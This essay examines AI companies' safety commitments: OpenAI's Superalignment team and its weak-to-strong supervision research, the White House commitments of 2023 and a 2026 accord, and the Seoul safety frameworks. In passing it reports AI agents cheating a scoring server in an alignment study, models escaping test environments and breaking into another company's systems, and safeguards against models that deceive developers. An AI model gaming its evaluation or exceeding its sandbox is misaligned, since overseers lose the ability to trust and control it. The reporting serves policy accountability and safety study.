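The team published its best-known result in December 2023. Companies usually train chatbots by having people rate a model's answers and then reinforcing the answers they rate highly. This stops working when people can't judge the answers, as with a million lines of code that nobody understands. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had no superhuman model to practise on, so they used a small AI model to play the human supervisor and a much larger one to play the superhuman AI. The experiment had three steps:

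1. They trained the small model on correct answers and measured its accuracy, the *weak performance*. They then had it label new examples, some of them wrongly.
2. They trained the large model on those flawed labels and measured its accuracy, the *weak-to-strong performance*.
3. They trained the large model on correct answers instead, to see how well it could do. This accuracy is the *strong ceiling*.

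The main measure is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong performance} - \text{weak performance}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak performance}}$$

If the small model scores 60 per cent, the large model trained on its labels scores 70, and the large model trained on correct labels scores 80, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 10/20, or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the large model did no better than the small one, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

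A large model can have a PGR above 0 even though its training rewards it for copying the small one. It has already learned a great deal from its earlier training on text, so the labels may only need to show it which task to do. It can then do the task better than the model that labelled the examples.

Burns and colleagues found that large models almost always outperformed their supervisors, though by widely varying amounts. On 22 language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was a model at the level of the much older GPT-2. They then added a *confidence loss*, a training term that strengthens the large model's confidence in its own answers even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25 per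 cent to nearly 80.

The results were worse on chess puzzles, where the smallest supervisors gave a PGR close to zero. Training in stages, with each model training a slightly larger one, helped on these puzzles.

The third task, reward modelling, was to predict which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. Companies use such predictions to train chatbots, so this task was the closest to real alignment work. It also gave the poorest results, with a PGR of roughly 10 per cent that almost never exceeded 20. Training in stages did not help.

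Burns and colleagues called their methods proofs of concept and listed ways the real problem could be harder. Their large models had learned from text written by people, which already included human-level answers to this sort of question. A superhuman model would have no superhuman examples to learn from. It might also be very good at predicting what a person would say, which would make it easier to copy human mistakes.

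The paper covers only part of what the team planned. OpenAI wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on a vast scale. One of Kahn's sources said the lack of compute had held back the more ambitious ideas, so the paper is poor evidence of what the team could have done with a fifth of OpenAI's chips.

### Whether the idea was sound

Other researchers have since reproduced the basic effect, but it often breaks down under conditions that a real supervisor would face. For example, people supervising a superhuman model would have to judge unfamiliar material. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) simulated this with images corrupted in 19 ways. For 11 of the 19 types of corruption, the large model did worse than its own supervisor.

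*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports bigger improvements when the supervising model was closer in size to the model it was training. This gives some support for supervising in stages, but is discouraging for people who would have to supervise a far more capable model in one step.

More labels don't necessarily help either. Burns and colleagues warned that a large model with unlimited data would copy its supervisor perfectly, including its mistakes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large experiments in which adding more labelled examples eventually eliminated the gains.

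One way to avoid unreliable labels is to have people label only easy examples and hope the model can then handle hard ones. Earlier studies reported good results from this, but *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found that training on easy problems was of limited use for hard ones. In *Trust Functions* (2026), a system instead learns which of the supervisor's labels to trust.

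The biggest advance came from Anthropic, a rival AI company, where Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner returned to the problem after both had worked on the 2023 paper. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) first had two people spend seven days tuning existing methods on a task much like reward modelling. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude model then spent five days on the same task and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

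The agents' best method also worked on mathematics, with a PGR of 0.94, and less well on computer code, with 0.47. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' second-best method made results on code worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. They suspected the problem was their way of drawing out the model's knowledge, the only one they had tried.

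The agents could also submit unlimited attempts to a server that scored them against the correct answers, an advantage that a human overseeing superhuman AI would lack. Some agents cheated, and the researchers disqualified those entries. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor.

Still, a method that went from 0.23 to 0.97 in under a week, even on two small models, was not a dead end in 2024. AI systems did the alignment research themselves in the study, which is also close to what Superalignment had planned. In August 2026 Anthropic released a further report, in which Claude trained models to do better on public tests for failures such as deception.

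### Why the team ran short

The evidence most directly supports the conclusion that OpenAI failed to deliver the computing power it promised. Everyone Kahn spoke to agreed that the team got far less than 20 per cent, and the New Yorker's sources later gave a figure consistent with this. Murati's reported remark suggests that at least one senior executive never expected to deliver the full amount.

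OpenAI may still have benefited from making the promise. Leike told the New Yorker that the team was "a pretty effective retention tool". Companies also got some credit for announcing climate targets, but OpenAI's gain was probably more valuable because experienced AI researchers are scarce and rivals compete to hire them.

Five of Kahn's sources said the team's trouble getting computing power worsened after Altman's return in November 2023, which suggests that losing Sutskever as a sponsor contributed. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. Both accounts could be right if the team began with too little and then found it harder to get more. The team had existed for only about four months before the board crisis, long enough for one or two quarterly budgets. Comparing those budgets with those from early 2024 would show how much difference Sutskever's absence made, but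 OpenAI has not published them.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, offered a different account the day after Leike published his criticisms. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes them saying that safety work had to keep up with "the stakes of each new model". They also wrote of a tight feedback loop and rigorous testing, and said that experience with real systems could guide future work. Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would work more on testing the models it was building and less on theories about controlling future ones.

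That is a defensible research strategy, because nobody knew what a superhuman model would look like, and tests on current models produce results that a company can use straight away. Altman and Brockman didn't dismiss the longer-term problem either. In the fuller text in Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*, they mention *scalable oversight*, the study of how people can supervise AI on tasks they can't easily judge, and promise research on "different timescales". Leike wrote of a long disagreement with OpenAI's leaders over the company's core priorities, in posts collected in *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*. So the two sides disagreed about strategy as well as computing power.

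But a change of strategy doesn't explain why the team was short of computing power from the beginning, if it was. Altman and Brockman did not claim that Superalignment's methods had failed, and the weak results on reward modelling had led Burns and colleagues to call for more research. OpenAI has never said that it dropped or reduced the 20 per cent commitment for strategic reasons. Three months later, Altman and Kwon both said that the promise still stood.

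### Moving staff and ending work

OpenAI told Axios that it was redistributing the team's work across the company. If so, the research could have continued without the team. That would depend on whether the same people kept working on the same problem with similar resources, and on whether anyone was responsible for the results.

In August 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that nearly half of the company's staff who had once focused on long-term risks had left within several months. Kokotajlo had himself resigned after losing trust in the company's leaders, and his estimate covers more than the Superalignment team. Leike and Kirchner continued some of the team's research at Anthropic, a competitor.

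Most of OpenAI's earlier alignment team had joined Superalignment, as Leike said at the time in a post reported in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Closing Superalignment therefore broke up the earlier team too, and did not simply return OpenAI to where it had been before July 2023.

Later in 2024 OpenAI also disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as a person at most kinds of work. Rosie Campbell, a former employee, testified about the closure in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that, under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, she also gave her "speculative opinion" that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of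 Musk's AI company. OpenAI publishes a safety framework and test results for its models, but it declined to comment for that article on its current approach to aligning AGI.

A third team, Mission Alignment, lasted less than two years. Altman announced it in September 2024, and in 2026 Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved its seven members to other teams. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist". Despite its name, the team's job was to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, not to research how to control AI. Routine reorganisation is a believable explanation, because the team was small, its leader stayed, and OpenAI had not publicly promised it a fixed share of resources.

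Superalignment is harder to explain that way, because it came with a large public promise and both of its leaders resigned. Reassigning its staff also made the promise harder to check. While the team existed, its members could compare the computing power they received with the promised 20 per cent. Once OpenAI had spread the work across the company, nobody outside management could add up how much computing power it received.

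### The five questions

| Question | Answer for the Superalignment promise |
|---|---|
| Was it specific enough to check? | Only in part. It had a percentage and a four-year term, but no yearly schedule and no published total. |
| What was the delivered share? | About 5 to 10 per cent for the team, if OpenAI owed it 20 per cent every year. The estimate comes from four people, and the two percentages may be shares of different totals. |
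| Did evidence show the safeguard not working? | No. The 2023 paper had mixed results, and OpenAI did not give them as a reason for closing the team. |
| What changed just before the lapse? | Sutskever lost his influence in November 2023, and he and Leike left in May 2024. The shortage of compute may have begun earlier. |
| Did OpenAI announce the lapse and give reasons? | It confirmed that it had disbanded the team and described its general approach to safety. It has not acknowledged any shortfall in compute. |

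These answers best fit a delivery failure, possibly followed by withdrawal after Sutskever left. The four years run until July 2027, so on the most lenient reading OpenAI still has time to provide the rest.

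## The White House voluntary commitments of 2023

OpenAI and six other companies made a set of safety promises to the White House in July 2023, the same month OpenAI announced Superalignment. President Biden and Vice President Harris had convened the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI that May, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The White House's fact sheet for the July announcement, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, said the administration would follow the promises with an executive order and seek bipartisan legislation.

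### What the companies promised

The companies made eight commitments:

1. To *red-team* their models, which means attacking them on purpose to find dangerous behaviour, using both their own staff and outsiders. The listed risks included biological and chemical weapons, hacking and models that act on their own.
2. To share information about dangers with other companies and with governments.
3. To protect their unreleased *model weights*, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who steals them can run the model.
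4. To reward outsiders who find and report flaws, usually through a "bug bounty".
5. To develop watermarks or other ways of showing that AI made a picture or recording.
6. To report publicly on what their models can do, where they fall short and how they performed in safety tests.
7. To do research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. To build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, such as climate change and cancer.

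Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple brought the total to 16 in July 2024.

The July text covered only models more powerful than the best available at the time, which included GPT-4. A company whose models never exceeded that level would have had no models to test. For the September signatories, the White House changed the threshold to the most advanced model each company had produced. Neither version had an end date. The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, so the commitments have not expired just because time has passed.

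The government arranged almost no checking of whether companies kept the commitments. O'Brien and Miller noted in their Associated Press coverage that some of the commitments called for outside oversight but did not say who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. Only the sixth commitment obliged a company to publish anything. The administration said it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities", but companies that ignored the reminders faced no penalty.

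### Thirty yes-or-no indicators

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, published in 2025, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani checked for themselves whether companies had kept the commitments. They took 30 phrases word for word from the commitments and turned each into a yes-or-no indicator. The seventh commitment, for example, became four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. They applied all 30 indicators to 16 companies, making 480 judgements.

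Wang and colleagues accepted only evidence that the companies had published by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, research papers and safety policies. Two of the researchers scored every item separately and supplied a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 of the 480 items, or 75.6 per cent, and the whole group settled the rest by discussion. This rate, which the researchers call substantial agreement, is less impressive than it sounds because two people who each said yes to a random half of the items would agree about half the time. The researchers attribute many of the disagreements to the commitments' vague wording, which suggests that the promises are hard to check.

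OpenAI scored highest, satisfying 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83.3 per cent. Anthropic followed with 80 per cent, Google with 76.7 and Microsoft with 73.3. Apple came last with 13.3 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53.3 per cent. (The abstract gives 54 and an earlier draft 52, so "about half" is as much precision as the figure will bear.)

Some indicators were much easier to satisfy than others:

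| Indicator | Companies that satisfied it (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Reports what its models can do | 16 |
| Belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Shares safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Red-teams for all the listed risks | 2 |
| Shares non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Empowers its trust and safety teams | 2 |
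| Has a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Helps citizens understand AI | 0 |

A company has commercial reasons to report what its models can do, and joining a forum takes little effort. Few companies showed that they had taken the more demanding steps. OpenAI had a high total score but did not get the point for empowering its trust and safety teams. That point required evidence that a team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

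Model-weight security had the lowest average score of the eight commitments, at 17 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks. The average score for rewarding outside reports of flaws was 34.4 per cent, and eight companies scored zero.

The first seven companies to sign averaged 69 per cent, while those that signed in September averaged 44.6 per cent. Both groups had at least 15 months before the cut-off, so the first group's extra two months are unlikely to explain the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business was already closer to meeting the commitments. If so, a high score partly reflects what a company would have done anyway.

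### Disclosure and conduct

A zero in the study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that they found the company had broken its promise. This difference matters most for the security of model weights. A company may have good reason not to describe its defences to potential attackers, so a company with excellent security could have scored zero by disclosing nothing. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each satisfied two of the three security indicators, so a company can evidently publish some information without giving away its defences.

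The lack of public evidence is much more informative for bug bounties than for weight security, because a company that wants strangers to report flaws has to tell them that it will pay. The eight zeros for outside reporting are therefore better evidence of a delivery failure than the eleven for weight security, even though there are fewer of them.

Some of the zeros also come from applying the same criteria to very different companies. Several signatories mostly do not develop their own models, so they have few weights to guard. Meta published the weights of its main models, but the commitment covered only unreleased weights. On watermarking, however, companies that made no pictures or sound usually got full marks because the commitment did not apply to them. This is largely why watermarking had the highest average, 92.2 per cent. Leaving out its four indicators would reduce the overall average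 to about 47 per cent.

A company could also earn a point without behaving well. The researchers gave credit for a helpful step even when the company was doing something else that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its services prevents the detection of some abuse. The study also excluded leaks and press reports, so the researchers could not consider a whistleblower's complaint about OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o. The whistleblower told the Washington Post that OpenAI had rushed the tests through in a week and planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI met the indicator for internal red-teaming because it had published evidence of doing some.

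The 53.3 per cent measures how many kinds of promised activity a company could document, so a company that did a little of everything would score higher than one that did half the list thoroughly. It is therefore not a delivered share. Calculating that share would require amounts, such as how many days of testing each model received, and the commitments did not specify any.

### The change of president

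Biden's White House was a sponsor only in the sense that it gave the commitments attention and authority; it paid for none of the companies' work. In October 2023 Biden signed the promised executive order, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. The Commerce Department also set up the US AI Safety Institute, which could test models itself.

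Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and soon afterwards directed officials to remove what he considered barriers to American leadership in AI. He did not argue that the reporting had failed to uncover dangerous models, so "withdrawal" is the right label for the order. As Wang and colleagues note, nobody undid the voluntary commitments, and by their own terms they still applied. But the administration that had promised to remind the companies of them had left office.

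This change cannot fully explain the companies' poor record, because the study's evidence stops twenty days before Trump took office, and the average was already about half. Companies might have eased off after the November 2024 election, when they could see that the sponsor was leaving, but there were similar complaints well before then. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the first signing, found adherence patchy.

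Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher interviewed for the article, said that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments but often carried them out weakly. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a risk the commitments named. Meta replied that it tested for hacking abilities that could be a precursor to self-copying. Google, Microsoft and Meta ran bug bounties that excluded *jailbreaks*, which are tricks for getting round a model's safety training. Stein-Perlman thought that even a bounty with many such exclusions arguably complied, because the commitment was so loosely worded.

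He also said that OpenAI's bounty excluded problems with its models, but Wang and colleagues later gave OpenAI the point for including AI systems in its programme. OpenAI may have changed the programme by then, or the two assessments may have used different standards. Either way, the commitment was badly specified from the start, because two careful readers could reach opposite verdicts on it.

So most of the shortfall at the end of 2024 probably came from weak delivery, missing disclosure and commitments that did not fit the companies signing them. Losing a sponsor may have made things worse afterwards, but the study covers only the period before that loss. Repeating the study would be fairly easy, since the researchers released all 480 scores, the reasons for them and their search scripts. A higher score would be hard to interpret, however, because California now requires large developers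 to publish some of the same information. A company could score better by obeying the law while doing less voluntarily.

### Federal testing after 2025

All 16 companies got their point for joining a forum because they belonged to the US AI Safety Institute's consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to let the institute test their models directly. Closing the institute would have removed the government's part in a commitment that companies could not fulfill alone.

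In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and kept voluntary testing agreements among its tasks. In May 2026 the department announced new agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes this as a sharp change from the White House's earlier preference for rapid innovation without guardrails.

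Google and Microsoft scored zero on sharing information with the government at the end of 2024. They would probably get the point now by the study's standard, and xAI never signed the 2023 commitments. On this one measure, companies did more under Trump, who revoked Biden's executive order, than under Biden, who obtained the commitments. After a safeguard loses its political sponsor, a new sponsor can take up a similar one for different reasons.

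But the new arrangement was harder for outsiders to follow. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that relied on a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that officials discussed the framework with the leading companies on 4 August but had no plans to publish it. Smaller developers were unhappy, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked the president to release the text. The 2023 commitments were public, although no official had the job of checking them. Officials do review models under the 2026 framework, but the public cannot read the rules, so it cannot tell if the government stops applying them.

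### The accord of September 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments, in some cases into other companies' systems. By September, 73 per cent of Americans polled by Reuters/Ipsos worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Congressional elections were due in November. The situation resembles the alarmed second stage of Downs's issue-attention cycle.

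On 29 September 2026, Trump and six executives signed a new voluntary agreement at the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, while other reports call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after Trump's preferred term for AI. The executives represented Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which was by then part of SpaceX. All of these companies except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments.

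*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) summarises reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, proposed the accord and circulated the draft. Microsoft and Amazon, which were among the first to sign the White House commitments in 2023, sent leaders to the lunch but did not sign the accord.

The text takes up one page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should establish:

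- Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, covering hacking, biological and chemical risks. The company should also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
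- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

This improves on the 2023 version by making a particular group of directors responsible for acting on the test results. It is also narrower, since its four layers, as reported, leave out watermarks, bug bounties and research on bias. The auditors reportedly answer to the board, whereas the sixth commitment of 2023 had companies report to the public. If a company's directors ignored a bad audit, outsiders might never know.

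The accord had no penalties and, when the companies signed it, no timetable. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that he said he would name someone to oversee the agreement and suggested an oversight committee of about ten people. They also quote Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, who doubted that it was wise to put so much faith in self-policing. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

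Zuckerberg answered that the accord was "a start" that the whole industry could agree to, and its text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Supporters of the 2023 commitments had made much the same case, telling Transformer that voluntary promises were faster than legislation and let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules. That argument is reasonable for the first set of promises but weaker for a second set three years later, particularly as Congress had not turned the first into law.

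The timetable dates from 3 December 2026, when the six companies met a government task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The wording for the board committee is softer, as a company "will aim to" have it meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

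These dates make the accord easier to check than anything in the 2023 text, since a company either has an auditor on 1 January or it doesn't. But as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the accord sets no date for the auditors to finish their work. A company can meet the first deadline by signing a contract. Rugaber and colleagues add that the companies were already doing some of what they agreed to, or had previously promised to do it, so a company with an auditor on 1 January may have hired that auditor before it signed the accord. To learn whether the accord changed anything, someone would have to compare each company's arrangements in January 2027 with those it had before the lunch on 29 September.

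## The Seoul commitments to publish and follow safety frameworks

On 21 May 2024, ten months after the first White House commitments, sixteen AI companies made a longer set of promises to the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea at a summit in Seoul. Each company promised to write down when a model would be too dangerous to build or release, publish the document and follow it. The documents were due by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

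A company could break this promise by publishing no frontier safety framework, or by publishing one and then not following it. Outsiders can check whether a company has published a framework far more easily than whether it is following it.

### What the companies promised

The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an archive of AI policy documents. Its eight numbered commitments oblige the companies to:

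- assess the risks of their most advanced models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it;
- explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds, and what they will do if a model reaches one;
- follow these rules, and assign enough people and money to the work;
- tell the public how they are carrying out the commitments, and what part outsiders play in checking them.

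Each company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not bring a risk below its threshold. The companies also reaffirmed all eight White House promises, extending them to seven firms that had not signed in Washington, including xAI, Mistral AI and Samsung.

The companies expected to change their approaches as the science developed, and promised to publish any changes and the reasons for them. A company can therefore weaken its framework without breaking this promise, as long as it publishes the change and explains why.

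Each company could choose its own thresholds and consider "other relevant risk factors" in doing so. But according to a note to the text, it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", so a threshold too vague to test would not meet that standard.

### From safety to action

The UK hosted the first summit, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. When the Seoul meeting closed, the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* said that the next task was to address how the world could realise AI's benefits. France named the third summit the AI Action Summit, and in Paris the US vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. India held the fourth, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026.

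The politicians behind the promise had also lost power. British prime minister Rishi Sunak and South Korean president Yoon Suk Yeol co-chaired the leaders' session at Seoul, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Sunak lost an election in July 2024. South Korea's parliament impeached Yoon that December, suspending him from office two months before the companies' deadline.

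The commitments did not name anyone to check the frameworks. Politico had reported that three of the four developers that agreed at Bletchley to let the UK test their models before release had not yet done so. Because of this, Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* asked the British technology ministry whether voluntary promises were enough. A spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who welcomed the commitments, said that governments would have to add regulation.

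The British government last updated its page on the commitments on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, to add new signatories. Two American non-profits did most of the checking. METR, which tests AI models and had helped to popularise safety frameworks, kept a list of which companies had published one. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded the companies and looked for broken promises.

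### Who published a framework

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks, and *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted 13 signatories that still had to produce one. Seven of the 13 eventually did. Four more companies joined the commitments after the summit, and two of them have published frameworks. The table, based on METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows the position at the end of 2025.

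| What the company published | Signed in May 2024 | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| A safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Something narrower | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Nothing | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts both as failures, bringing its total to eight of the 20 signatories. It notes that none of the three Chinese signatories, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, had published a framework, but the other five companies it counts as failures came from several countries.

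The Midas Project was stricter, because it also judged what the frameworks contained. Its press release of 19 February 2025, carried in Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), reported that ten of the original 16 companies had not fully kept the promise. Meta was among them, even though it had published a framework. Six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-minus.

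xAI was late. By the deadline it had published only a draft, which Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes as largely placeholders. The fuller version came out in August 2025, six months late.

The companies that published no framework could argue that they didn't have to, because the commitments cover only "frontier" models, meaning those that match or exceed the most advanced ones available. Inflection has a fairly good case, since Microsoft had hired its founders and most of its staff two months before the Seoul summit. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* defines a leading group of five developers, and seven of the 12 companies that published frameworks were outside it. A company that knew it had no frontier model could also have declined to sign the commitments.

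These cases are delivery failures, and quiet abandonment wherever the company never explained itself.

### What the frameworks contain

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Lily Stelling and five colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the 12 published frameworks. They used 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each from 0 (no mention) to 100 (an exemplary commitment). A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. Two researchers produced the first scores, and two others reviewed all 780.

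Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 33. The median was 18 per cent, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company matching the highest score achieved by any company on each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median.

| Area | Median score | Best existing practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
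| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Measuring risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies can borrow risk officers, audits and board committees from older industries. At least one AI company has already committed to most of these, so a company without them has mostly chosen not to adopt them. In measuring risk, however, even the best practices combined reach only 39 per cent, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do it well.

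Only Anthropic documented a dedicated executive in charge of its framework. At OpenAI, the Superalignment team struggled to get computing power after it lost its most powerful supporter. A framework with no senior executive responsible for it could have the same trouble from the start.

These percentages do not measure how much of their Seoul commitments the companies kept. A score of 100 would mean matching the standards of a nuclear operator, which no company promised in Seoul. The researchers also scored documents rather than conduct, so a careful company with a short framework would score badly. The paper discloses that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

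According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine of the 12 frameworks set capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a release and eight set conditions for halting development. Only the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all three. So by the end of 2025, six of the 20 signatories had published the central elements they promised in Seoul. METR checked only whether each element was present, not how good it was.

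Many of these elements were hard to test. All 12 companies scored below 25 per cent on stating, in terms an outsider could verify, how much risk they would accept. Some thresholds also depended on what other companies did, much like competitor clauses. Google DeepMind's 2025 revision let it consider how much risk a model added compared with competitors' models, and Meta's highest threshold applied only if its model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. The Seoul promise to stop has no exception for what rivals do, though a company might claim one because it is free to define its own thresholds.

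### The disputed wording of OpenAI's framework

Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, sorts companies' lapses into three kinds: evading the rules, ignoring them and changing them. The main example of evasion is OpenAI's February 2026 release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model.

It was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside review from when that version of the framework was published, listed what a High cybersecurity rating would require. The requirements included security controls, protection against misuse and, for large-scale use inside OpenAI, *misalignment safeguards*, which protect against a model that deceives its developers or works against them.

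OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a report published with the model, describes the company's monitoring of how its staff use the model. OpenAI admitted that it did this monitoring after the use had taken place, and that it would not be adequate for the formal report on internal safeguards that its framework describes. But it argued that the model did not require such safeguards. It said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require them only for a model that also had *long-range autonomy*, the ability to work independently for long periods. It promised to clarify the wording in future versions.

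The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating its own safety framework, and therefore a new California law that requires large developers to follow their frameworks. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI was confident it had complied. A spokesperson said the model had not shown long-range autonomy, based on indirect tests and the views of internal experts. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

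Long before anyone had a stake in the answer, the outside review said only that a High rating would "probably" require misalignment safeguards, so OpenAI did not invent the ambiguity when the question arose. OpenAI also raised the problem itself in a public document.

The rest of OpenAI's defence is weaker. The company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level for cybersecurity, but applied the cybersecurity safeguards because it could not rule this out. But for autonomy, it treated the absence of evidence as a reason to leave safeguards out, while conceding that it had no robust test. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* had listed long-range autonomy among the areas for which the company was still developing evaluations. According to the system card, US government testers also saw the model produce new results after tens of hours of work on difficult hacking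 tasks, which is at least some evidence of autonomy.

The dispute resumed in July 2026, after two newer OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models had worked independently for days. OpenAI could hardly use the same defence for these models, though their behaviour doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex could have done the same.

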